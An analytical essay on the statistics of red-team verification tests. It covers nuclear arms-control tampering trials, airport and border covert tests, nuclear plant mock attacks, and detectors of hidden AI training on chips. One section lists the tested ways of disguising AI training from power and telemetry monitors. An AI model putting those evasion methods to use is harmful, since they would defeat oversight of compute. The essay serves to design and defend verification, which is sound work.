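Experts also missed many of the fakes when their data was limited. After the field work, five three-man teams from the weapons laboratories judged the same nine designs on paper. Using only the data that the field inspectors could have collected, they recognised none of the fakes at the lowest level and 55% with X-rays. With complete information on the disassembled weapons, they judged every design correctly, though some were only 99% sure that the real ones would have worked as designed.

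That result points towards more access, which the hosts had strong reason to limit because it exposed secret information. X-rays nearly doubled the number of secret items exposed, from 60 to 112, and still left more than a third of the fakes unrecognised. According to a staff memo, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), only firing the weapons could give positive assurance that they were real. More recent proposals are meant to avoid this trade-off by confirming that a warhead matches a reference without recording its design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* covers two of them, from 2014 and 2016, which their inventors supported with calculations and arguments in principle. It cites no published exercise like FT-34 for either one.

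### Seven detections in 187 evasions

The memo added that US government officials had decided it would not matter whether the weapons were real as long as the agreed amount of nuclear material was transferred. On that view, the laboratory tests mattered most, and the inspectors did far worse in them.

The inspectors had to confirm the purity and isotopic composition of the uranium and plutonium in laboratories that the hosts ran. In some analyses, the hosts had secretly altered an instrument or swapped a material, usually to make the uranium look about 2% better than it was. The hosts tampered with 187 of the 504 analyses, each of a single sample, and the inspectors detected seven of those 187.

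In the test's main exercise, the military teams checked material from the dismantled objects. Some of the same men then formed new two-man teams and analysed specially prepared uranium samples. Finally, three professional scientists from the company that ran the plant analysed the same samples under the same tampering. The last column gives the exact upper bound on p, calculated as if all the attempts were independent.

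| Stage | Evasions | Detected | p at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, main exercise | 48 | 3 | 15% |
| Uranium, main exercise | 32 | 0 | 9% |
| Special uranium samples, first military group | 47 | 3 | 16% |
| Special uranium samples, second military group | 48 | 1 | 10% |
| Special uranium samples, professional scientists | 12 | 0 | 22% |
| All stages | 187 | 7 | 7% |

The overall detection rate was 3.7%, with an exact lower bound of 1.8%. If the independence assumption held, inspectors working in a host's laboratory would catch between one in 55 and one in 14 evasions of these kinds.

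The scientists in the last stage detected none of twelve evasions, but twelve trials are too few to show that expertise was useless or harmful. The scientists were specialists in the three kinds of analysis, took longer over each sample than the military teams, and spent part of that time listing ways someone could deceive them. The military teams had caught only four of 95 evasions on the same samples, and anyone with that detection rate would miss all twelve about 60% of the time. The scientists' true rate could have been the same as the military teams', or several times higher.

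The scoring was also strict. In the main uranium exercise, a team got credit for a detection only if it said how the hosts had cheated. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counted no valid detections at that stage, yet it listed among the technical problems faulty equipment that led inspectors to detect evasion there. A looser rule might have produced a count above zero. There is no count of false alarms among the 317 honest operations, so the summary does not show whether the seven detections reflect skill or a general habit of suspicion.

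### Why 187 overstates the evidence

Three of the seven detections came from one malfunction. An instrument that the hosts had modified gave a reading that did not fit what one team could see in its samples. The team noticed the mismatch on three samples, and each was recorded as a separate detection. After the hosts corrected the fault, later evasions of the same kind succeeded.

Another detection came when a laboratory technician mentioned a change to an instrument in front of the inspectors, not realising what it meant. The organisers then briefed the technicians more fully, and nobody made that mistake again. The other three detections came from the plutonium laboratory, where inspectors spotted two substitutions and correctly estimated the impurities that the hosts had added to a third sample.

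So the seven detections come from at most five events, and the hosts learned from two of them. The count of evasions is also inflated. For each special sample they doctored, the hosts tampered with all three analyses because the results had to agree, so the scientists' twelve operations involved only four samples. If the three analyses of a sample would have been either all detected or all missed, the scientists detected none of four evasions, and the upper bound on p rises from 22% to 53%.

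The same applies to the whole record, in which the 187 evasions are spread over 17 team assignments, an average of 11 per team. With a correlation of 0.5 within teams, the effective number of trials would be about 31. Even 31 is too high, because all the teams faced the same few tricks on the same rigged equipment.

The malfunction and the remark should still count, even though the hosts had fixed both. Excluding them would be like deleting a miss because the developer has since patched the device. Real cheats also have equipment that fails and technicians who talk, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected even the best-prepared schemes to fail sometimes. Counting the malfunction once is fairer than counting it three times or leaving it out. For a host that has already rehearsed and corrected its mistakes, however, the most relevant evidence is the final stage, in which everything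 worked, and that stage had only twelve operations.

The agency called the 4% detection rate "a substantial risk for the evader", but also concluded that inspectors are easy to deceive in a laboratory they don't control. Both can be true. A host that tampered with 50 operations, each with an independent 3.7% chance of detection, would have an 85% chance of being detected at least once. But if one hidden modification protects all 50, the chance might be hardly higher than for a single operation. The agency recommended giving inspectors complete control of the laboratory, which would prevent this kind of evasion, so inspectors wouldn't have to detect it.

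### Airport checkpoints

In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners at US airports had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. Testers from the Department of Homeland Security had posed as passengers and tried to bring potential weapons through checkpoints. In one test, an alarm went off and a screener searched the tester by hand, but missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

The count comes from unnamed officials who had heard the results, so it deserves some caution. The department's inspector general would not give figures in public. According to Techdirt's *TSA*, he called the results of his latest tests "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport tested. The Washington Times (2015) reported that there were eight airports and described these tests as a new round that followed the leaked failures. The 67 misses and the eight airports may therefore belong to different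 rounds.

If the count is right, the screeners caught three of 70, or 4%. The exact bounds on p are 1.2% and 10.7%. The 4% is for the whole checkpoint. In testimony reproduced by the blog emptywheel, the inspector general said that the tests covered the system under real-world conditions, not its separate parts, and that the failures involved technology, procedures and people.

Screening takes place at 450 airports, according to DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), the inspector general's unclassified summary. The eight tested airports are a small share of these, and the public accounts do not explain how the testers chose them. If the choice was random, poor results at all eight imply, with 95% confidence, that at most 31% of airports were performing well. This figure comes from the zero-miss formula,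 with each airport as a trial. If the testers chose airports they already suspected, the results cannot provide such a bound.

Dependence between the tests hardly weakens the evidence that the checkpoints performed poorly. If all tests at the same airport always had the same outcome, the 70 tests would count as only eight. Even then, if all eight were misses, the upper bound on the detection probability p would be 31%, far below any standard a government would accept for a checkpoint. The result looks even worse because the testers had no special knowledge or training, according to the inspector general, so a trained attacker would presumably have done at least as well.

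One leaked count isn't a fair sample of all such tests, because results this bad are more likely to reach a journalist. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) mentions eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. The next round, reported in DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), again found weaknesses in both the screeners and their equipment. The 4% detection rate is evidence about the checkpoints tested in one period, and the rate in other years could have been considerably better.

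### Radiation detectors at the border

An exercise by GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, had only two trials. On 14 December 2005, two teams of undercover investigators drove radioactive sources into the United States, one team from Canada and the other from Mexico. According to GAO's *Border Security* (2006), the radiation monitors at both crossings signalled correctly. Border officers searched both cars and confirmed with handheld instruments that the sources were there. The investigators showed them forged papers, and the officers let both teams in.

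The result depends on what counts as a catch. The monitors detected both sources, which supports a p of at least 22%. The border as a whole stopped neither of the two teams, which supports a p of at most 78%. Both bounds are weak, and they don't conflict because they describe different probabilities. A verification device also raises alarms for inspectors to judge, and they might likewise accept an operator's explanation.

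GAO chose two of the 154 land ports of entry, but not at random, and it stated that it was not evaluating whether the officers' procedures were adequate. Its investigators and officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also disagreed about how well the trial matched the threat. The investigators believed they had carried enough material for two dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but the commission's threshold for concern was much higher.

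Even so, the two trials were useful because they exposed a gap that could be identified and acted on without a confidence interval. Officers had no way to check whether a licence was genuine, and the border agency agreed to develop a check with the commission.

The border agency ran many more tests of its own, carrying out 144 covert operations from 2006 to 2013 at 86 locations chosen from a list of 655 ports, checkpoints and other sites. GAO concluded in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) that these operations gave only a limited assessment of the ability to stop nuclear smuggling. It later testified that success rates had differed between types of facility. An average over all 144 operations would therefore be a poor guide to any single type, and a smuggler could choose the type with the weakest defenses.

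### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Most evasions succeeded in the laboratory and at the airports. In force-on-force exercises, by contrast, a mock adversary attacks a nuclear site and the guards usually stop it. These exercises measure whether guards stop an attack rather than whether a device detects one, but the arithmetic is the same.

Every three years, inspectors from the US regulator visit each power plant and each of two fuel facilities that handle weapons-usable material. They study the guards' positions and plans, test attacks on a model of the site, and then design scenarios aimed at its possible weaknesses, with help from US special forces. At a power plant, the mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons, and a separate shift of guards protects the site during the exercise.

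The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 lists 33 exercises. The guards' defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. "Marginal" means that the attackers destroyed some of their targets but not a complete set. The record supports a p of at least 78% if only an effective defence counts as a success, or at least 82% if a marginal one also counts. POWER, a trade magazine, reported one failure in 23 exercises in 2014, which supports a p of at least 81%.

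These exercises cover their population much better than the airport tests do, because every site is tested. The results are harder to apply to a single plant. Inspectors normally run two exercises per visit, and two successes out of two support a p of only 22% for that plant. The two exercises also share a guard force and a layout, so they may provide less evidence than two independent trials would. A governor who wanted to know whether a particular plant was safe would learn little from that plant's record and would have to rely mainly on how similar plants had performed.

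The results also apply only to the kinds of attack the exercises allow. The attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics must fit a threat that the regulator defines in advance. The commission sensibly cancelled two exercises in 2025 because of bad weather, but a real attacker might choose to attack in those conditions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reports eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. This shows that failures are uncommon, but we can't calculate a miss rate from the count alone, and the commission doesn't give the total number of exercises per year alongside it.

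After the cycle ending in 2028, the commission plans to observe one exercise per visit, conducted by the plant's own operator. A single success supports a p of only 5%. The change in who designs the attack may matter more, because an operator has less reason than an outside inspector to look for a scenario that its guards would lose.

### Refuting a high p and establishing one

The airport and nuclear-plant exercises had similar-sized records with opposite results, but the airport result supports a firmer conclusion. The checkpoints made only 3 catches in 70 trials, which rules out any claim that they were good. The guards succeeded in 30 of 33 trials, but this does not establish that they stop 90% of attacks. Guards with exactly a 0.9 probability of success would do at least that well 58% of the time, and guards with a 0.8 probability would do so 8% of the time.

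The difference arises because the claims that matter to governments are about detection probabilities close to 100%. If p is at least 0.9, the probability of two misses in two attempts is at most 0.1^2, or 1%. Two misses are therefore enough to reject the claim at 95% confidence, while supporting it takes 29 catches in a row. The table compares the two tasks for other claims.

| Claim | Straight misses that refute it | Straight catches that establish it |
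|---|---|---|
| p is at least 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| p is at least 0.80 | 2 | 14 |
| p is at least 0.90 | 2 | 29 |
| p is at least 0.95 | 1 | 59 |
| p is at least 0.99 | 1 | 299 |

Refuting a claimed detection probability of 50% takes as many attempts as establishing it. As the claim approaches 100%, establishing it takes increasingly more attempts than refuting it. A device that good should almost never miss, so each miss is strong evidence against the claim. Each catch is only weak evidence for it, because a mediocre device usually catches the attempt too.

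Misses are even more informative than catches when the adversary can choose the attack. Two misses against one tool are enough to show a usable weakness, but two catches with that tool don't show whether the device would detect others. Unskilled testers have a similar effect, because their successes are especially strong evidence against the device and their failures are only weak evidence that it works.

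Misses can also mislead. Two misses with the same cause may count as only one, so a refutation based on the minimum number of attempts is fragile, unlike one based on the 67 misses at the airports. The owner may also show that the testers had help no adversary would get, or may repair the flaw, in which case the misses describe an older device. Refuting a claim of 90% also does not show that p is low, since p could still be as high as 78% after two misses in two attempts.

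The same arithmetic works against a state that wants to cheat, because the state needs evidence that p is close to zero. In FT-34, the final twelve evasions all went undetected, but a host relying on those twelve alone could be confident only that p was below 22%. It would need 299 undetected rehearsals against realistic inspectors to be 95% sure that p was under 1% per attempt. A government that would face serious consequences if caught might hesitate to cheat on the strength of twelve successes.

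## Designing an exercise and stating its result

As of October 2026, no independent red team appears to have published counts of caught and missed attempts against a tamper-evident enclosure or network tap made for AI chips. The closest substitutes are a few studies in which researchers tried to fool detectors they had built themselves.

### Tests published by late 2026

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that an outside red team assess the finished enclosure design, but reports no such assessment. Cankaya and colleagues specified their Secure Gateway Device on paper and only estimated the cost of a demonstration unit. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya writes that this kind of tap still needs engineering validation and red-teaming. One open problem is how the tap could raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot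 suppress.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested memory wipes, which overwrite a machine's memory with numbers that an inspector can check, so that no hidden data survives. The firm's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes for one tray of a modern AI server, or more than a day if it includes the disks. The tests measured speed and coverage, but nobody tried to hide data from a wipe, so there are no catches or misses to count.

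The most promising plan is for a testbed that Lucid Computing is building on two servers with 16 H100 chips. The government-funded institute that hosts the servers writes the attack plan, Lucid does not see it in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described the testbed in mid-2026 as already operating, but no results seem to be public yet. One of the testbed's acceptance targets is to detect an unauthorised change in the chips' location. The published plan doesn't give the number of times the red team will try this. A single detection would meet the target as written but would support a detection probability p of only 5%.

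Counts exist for detectors that try to recognise AI training from a chip's physical behaviour. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and trained a classifier to tell training from inference. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded each of 17 models ten times per disguise, which gave 680 five-second recordings. The table gives the share detected, as a 95% interval over the models.

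| Evasion strategy | Classifier had seen no evasions | Classifier had seen the other three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the update of the model's weights | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Training a small add-on, mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, after adding a special rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

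If 100% means the classifier caught all 170 recordings of a strategy, and the recordings were independent, p would be at least 98%. But ten recordings of the same model on the same chip are nearly repeats. Counting each model once gives 17 trials and a lower bound of 84%. The last row is a retest after a repair, because Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the special rule to catch the strategy that had been getting through. They say that the four attacks are not a comprehensive evaluation.

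Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect hidden training from Nvidia chips' power, temperature and memory readings. Over five rounds, they invented evasions and retrained the classifier on them, making 421 evasion runs in 20 families. They also tested each family on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Average accuracy was 92%, but the detection rate was below 90% for five families. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the detection rate for the hardest case was 43%.

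If each family counts as one trial, 15 successes out of 20 support the claim, at the 90% level, that the classifier would detect at least 54% of new families. The claim holds only if the new families come from the same source as the old ones, and the same two researchers invented all 20. They also assumed that some other mechanism stops the operator from falsifying the readings, so the study did not test tampering.

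In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre. Of eight ways to hide training, the only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. A simulation can supply any number of trials, so the uncertainty is whether a real data centre behaves like the simulated one.

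The two power studies also measured the overhead of evasion. In small-scale training, Kimpson and colleagues' successful method needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result, and Gargiulo and Kulp's strategies slowed training by 28% to 69%. A red team should record this overhead for every miss, because a state may not want to use a method that more than triples the computation it needs.

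### How many attempts

An exercise can go wrong by passing a poor device or by failing a good one. The bounds in earlier sections control only the first error. Suppose a government requires p to be at least 0.9 with 95% confidence and plans 29 attempts with no misses allowed. A device with p = 0.95 exceeds the requirement, but it detects all 29 attempts only 23% of the time (0.95^29). Even a device with p = 0.99 fails about one exercise in four.

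Longer plans that allow misses, like those for perimeter sensors, do better. Each plan in the table passes a device with p = 0.9 just under 5% of the time.

| Attempts | Misses allowed | Passes if p = 0.95 | Passes if p = 0.98 | Passes if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

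To choose a row, the organisers have to guess how good the device is. If they think p is about 0.99, 46 attempts are enough, but if they think it is about 0.95, they need 179 to give the device even a four in five chance of passing. At three weeks per attempt, one specialist would need more than two and a half years for the first plan and about ten years for the second. It may take less effort to improve the device until it is well above the standard than to prove that it is slightly above it.

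These plans fix the number of misses allowed, so the team can stop as soon as the device exceeds it. The device has failed by then, and stopping early changes none of the percentages.

A team that can afford only ten attempts must accept a weaker claim. If it allows no misses, a pass supports a p of at least 74%, and a device with p = 0.95 passes 60% of the time. Allowing one miss lowers the supported p to at least 61% but raises the same device's chance of passing to 91%. Which plan is better depends on whether a claim of 61% would be useful to the governments, and they should settle that before the team destroys ten enclosures.

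### The chance that the result will persuade anyone

Each column of the table assumes a value of p, but nobody knows p before the exercise. A Bayesian uses the prior to average the chance of passing across possible values of p. The result is the probability, before any attempt, that the exercise will support the claim. Some statisticians call this probability the assurance of the design.

Suppose the engineers think p is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.70. A device with p = 0.70 has almost no chance of passing, so the assurance is half the figure in the last column: 37% for the 29-attempt plan and 46% for the 46-attempt plan. No plan can raise it much above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the device should fail.

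The same calculation shows how much the exercise could achieve for each analyst who disagreed about five catches. Suppose each wants to be 95% sure that p exceeds 0.9, and the team makes exactly as many attempts as that analyst needs if every attempt is caught.

| Prior | Straight catches needed | Chance of getting them, under that prior |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist, Beta(9, 1) | 20 | 31% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 28 | 3.4% |
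| Sceptic, Beta(1, 4) | 72 | 1 in 1.3 million |

A larger exercise that allows misses would improve these chances, but only up to a limit. An analyst's possible posterior probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the prior probability. The chance of ending up at least 95% sure therefore cannot exceed the prior probability divided by 0.95. This limit is 64% for the optimist, 10.5% for the uniform prior and about 0.01% for the sceptic.

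A government with the sceptic's prior should therefore say before the exercise that no affordable number of attempts is likely to change its mind about a 90% standard. It might still accept a weaker claim. Nine straight catches would make it 95% sure that p exceeds 0.5, and both governments could then agree on that claim, but the sceptic would expect such a run only once in 715 exercises.

### Blank trials

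Counting catches doesn't reveal whether a seal always looks broken or an inspector is careless. An inspector who reports tampering on nine enclosures out of ten, without looking at them, would catch five attempts out of five 59% of the time, as often as a working device with p = 0.9.

The remedy is the kind of blind test that sponsors of the Los Alamos seal studies rarely paid for, with blanks, which nobody has attacked, mixed in among the attacked enclosures. The careless inspector would clear five blanks only once in 100,000 exercises. Let f be the false-alarm probability, the chance that inspectors report tampering on a blank. If they clear all m blanks, the zero-miss formula applies with f in place of q:

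f is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Blanks, all cleared | f at most | False alarms per 1,000 honest inspections, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 451 |
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 20 | 14% | 139 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |

Five catches and five cleared blanks are compatible with p = 55% or with f = 45%, and a device with both would be little better than a coin flip. A blank usually takes much less work than an attack, since no specialist has to spend weeks on it, so an exercise with five attacks could easily include 59 blanks.

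The false-alarm probability has to be low because most inspections will presumably be of honest sites. Suppose a state has opened one enclosure in 100, p is 95% and f is 5%. Then 10,000 inspections would produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors made the same kind of error in FT-34 when some of them guessed. Cankaya warns that if a verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement "will quickly collapse under false positives". A cheating state also benefits from frequent false alarms, because it can dismiss a real one as another malfunction.

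Frequent observation makes this worse. If observations were independent, a detector that gives a false alarm in 1% of five-minute observations would give at least one on 94% of days. Kimpson and colleagues therefore state a separate false-alarm rate of 0.1% for their full-day test. With one such test a day, an honest site would have a false alarm about once in three years, and 100 honest sites would have about 36 a year in total.

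A detection rate is only meaningful next to the false-alarm rate at the same alarm threshold, because lowering the threshold raises both. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.1% on ordinary workloads, and they point out that a regulator could catch more training by choosing a lower threshold and accepting more false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold of their special rule so that it raised no alarm on any of their 420 recordings of inference and other innocent work. The formula's 0.7% bound on f for 420 cleared blanks doesn't apply here, because the threshold was chosen to produce that result. A valid bound requires fresh recordings, so Gargiulo and Kulp also estimate the rate on recordings left out of the calibration.

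Several details decide whether the blanks are a fair test:

- The red team should handle blanks just as it handles the other enclosures, taking each away for as long as an attack lasts, or the inspectors may recognise an attacked enclosure by its absence.
- Some blanks should have had an innocent mishap, such as a power cut, rough transport or a fan replacement. Cankaya argues that testing has to identify the typical false positives and what causes them.
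- Inspectors shouldn't know how many enclosures the team attacked. If they know that it was five out of ten, they can rank the ten and report the five most suspicious, which is easier than judging each one separately. The organisers can prevent this by fixing the number of attacks and drawing the number of blanks at random.
- Inspectors must record each verdict before anyone reveals the key, including their verdict on any faint scratch.

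### Measuring how close each attempt came

A count of catches does not distinguish narrow ones from overwhelming ones. If the device compares a measurement with an alarm threshold, the organisers can also record the margin by which each attempt exceeded the threshold.

Suppose an enclosure raises an alarm when the resistance of its mesh changes by 2%. In ten drilling attempts, the change averages 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The average margin is 3.0 points, or 2.5 standard deviations. If margins follow a normal distribution, p is the share of that distribution above zero. With a known average and standard deviation, 90% of margins would be above zero once the average was 1.28 standard deviations above it. Ten attempts only estimate these two numbers, so the average has to be further away. A normal tolerance bound gives the distance required:

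| Claim, with 95% confidence | 5 margins | 10 margins | 20 margins | Straight catches needed without margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p at least 0.90 | 3.41 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 29 |
| p at least 0.95 | 4.20 | 2.91 | 2.40 | 59 |
| p at least 0.99 | 5.74 | 3.98 | 3.30 | 299 |

The middle columns are in standard deviations. At 2.5 standard deviations, the ten drillings support a p of at least 90%. The ten catches alone support only a p of at least 74%, and it would take 29 catches in a row to support 90% that way.

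The additional 16 points come from the assumption that margins are normal, and ten measurements are too few to test it well. Suppose that 15% of attempts use a glass probe that leaves the resistance unchanged, and that the rest have margins averaging three standard deviations above zero. The true p is then about 85%. One exercise in five would include no glass probe, and in most of those, the ten margins would look normal and support the false claim that p is at least 90%. The 74% bound from the count would still be true.

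Natural variation in materials may well be close to normally distributed, but an adversary looks for whatever produces the smallest signal. An operator who knows the threshold can practise on a spare unit until the change stays below 2%. If a red team isn't trying to do this, its margins are weak evidence of what an operator who is trying would achieve. The tolerance bound is therefore best kept for component tests, such as those in which a factory drills holes in the same mesh with the same bit.

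Organisers can still use margins to see when a perfect record is likely to end. Suppose the margins in five successive attempts are 4.1, 3.2, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4 points. The device has caught all five, but the attackers are clearly learning, and a straight line fitted to the margins predicts that the sixth attempt will fall below the threshold. The five attempts don't have the same detection probability, so the bound of 55% isn't valid for them either. Publishing the margins takes organisers almost no extra work. Gargiulo and Kulp went further and released all of their recordings, so others can try different thresholds.

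### A model statement

Here is how a red team might report five catches in five attempts on a fictional enclosure.

> Five specialists each made one attempt to open a Model A enclosure and close it again without leaving a trace. All five drilled through the side wall with a metal bit and tried no other method of entry. Each had a new enclosure, the design drawings, one practice unit and three weeks. The organisers fixed the number of attempts in advance and excluded none. The manufacturer did not change the design during the exercise, and there were no earlier rounds. Two inspectors examined the five enclosures and nine that nobody had attacked, in random order, for 30 minutes each, without knowing how many had been attacked. They reported tampering on all five attacked enclosures and on none of the others. If the attempts were independent, this result supports a detection probability of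 at least 55% against this method under these conditions, with 95% confidence. If all five attempts were bound to have the same outcome, the result supports a lower bound of only 5%. The false-alarm probability is at most 28%, also with 95% confidence. The chance that the detection probability exceeds 90% is 0.8% under the sceptical prior, Beta(1, 4), 47% under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and 77% under the optimistic prior, Beta(9, 1). Both governments approved these priors before the exercise.

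The five specialists worked separately, but the same two inspectors judged every enclosure. The statement gives both 55% and 5% so that readers can decide how much the shared inspectors matter. If the manufacturer had repaired the enclosure partway through, the statement would list the catches and misses before and after the repair and give a bound only for the final version.

A minister may read only one sentence about the result. A fair one would be: "Inspectors caught all five attempts to drill into the enclosure, which shows that they would catch at least 55% of such attempts, with 95% confidence." Any further editing should keep the words "such attempts", which limit the claim to drilling into the enclosure.

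The next table lists claims that someone might draw from the same exercise but that it does not support.

| Claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The enclosure detects 100% of tampering." | A device with p = 0.7 catches five out of five about 17% of the time. |
| "There is a 95% probability that p is above 55%." | The probability depends on the prior. It is 97% under the uniform prior and 64% under the sceptical one. |
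| "The enclosure meets the 90% standard." | That takes 29 catches in a row. A device with p = 0.6 would have the same record in 8% of exercises. |
| "A state would be caught at least 55% of the time." | A state can choose a method that the team did not try. |
| "False alarms are rare." | Nine cleared blanks are compatible with a false alarm in more than one honest inspection in four. |
| "It is better than the rival enclosure, which caught four out of five." | If the two were equally good, the one miss in ten attempts had an even chance of falling on either. |
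| "The new version, with a stronger hinge, is at least as good." | Nobody attacked the new version. |
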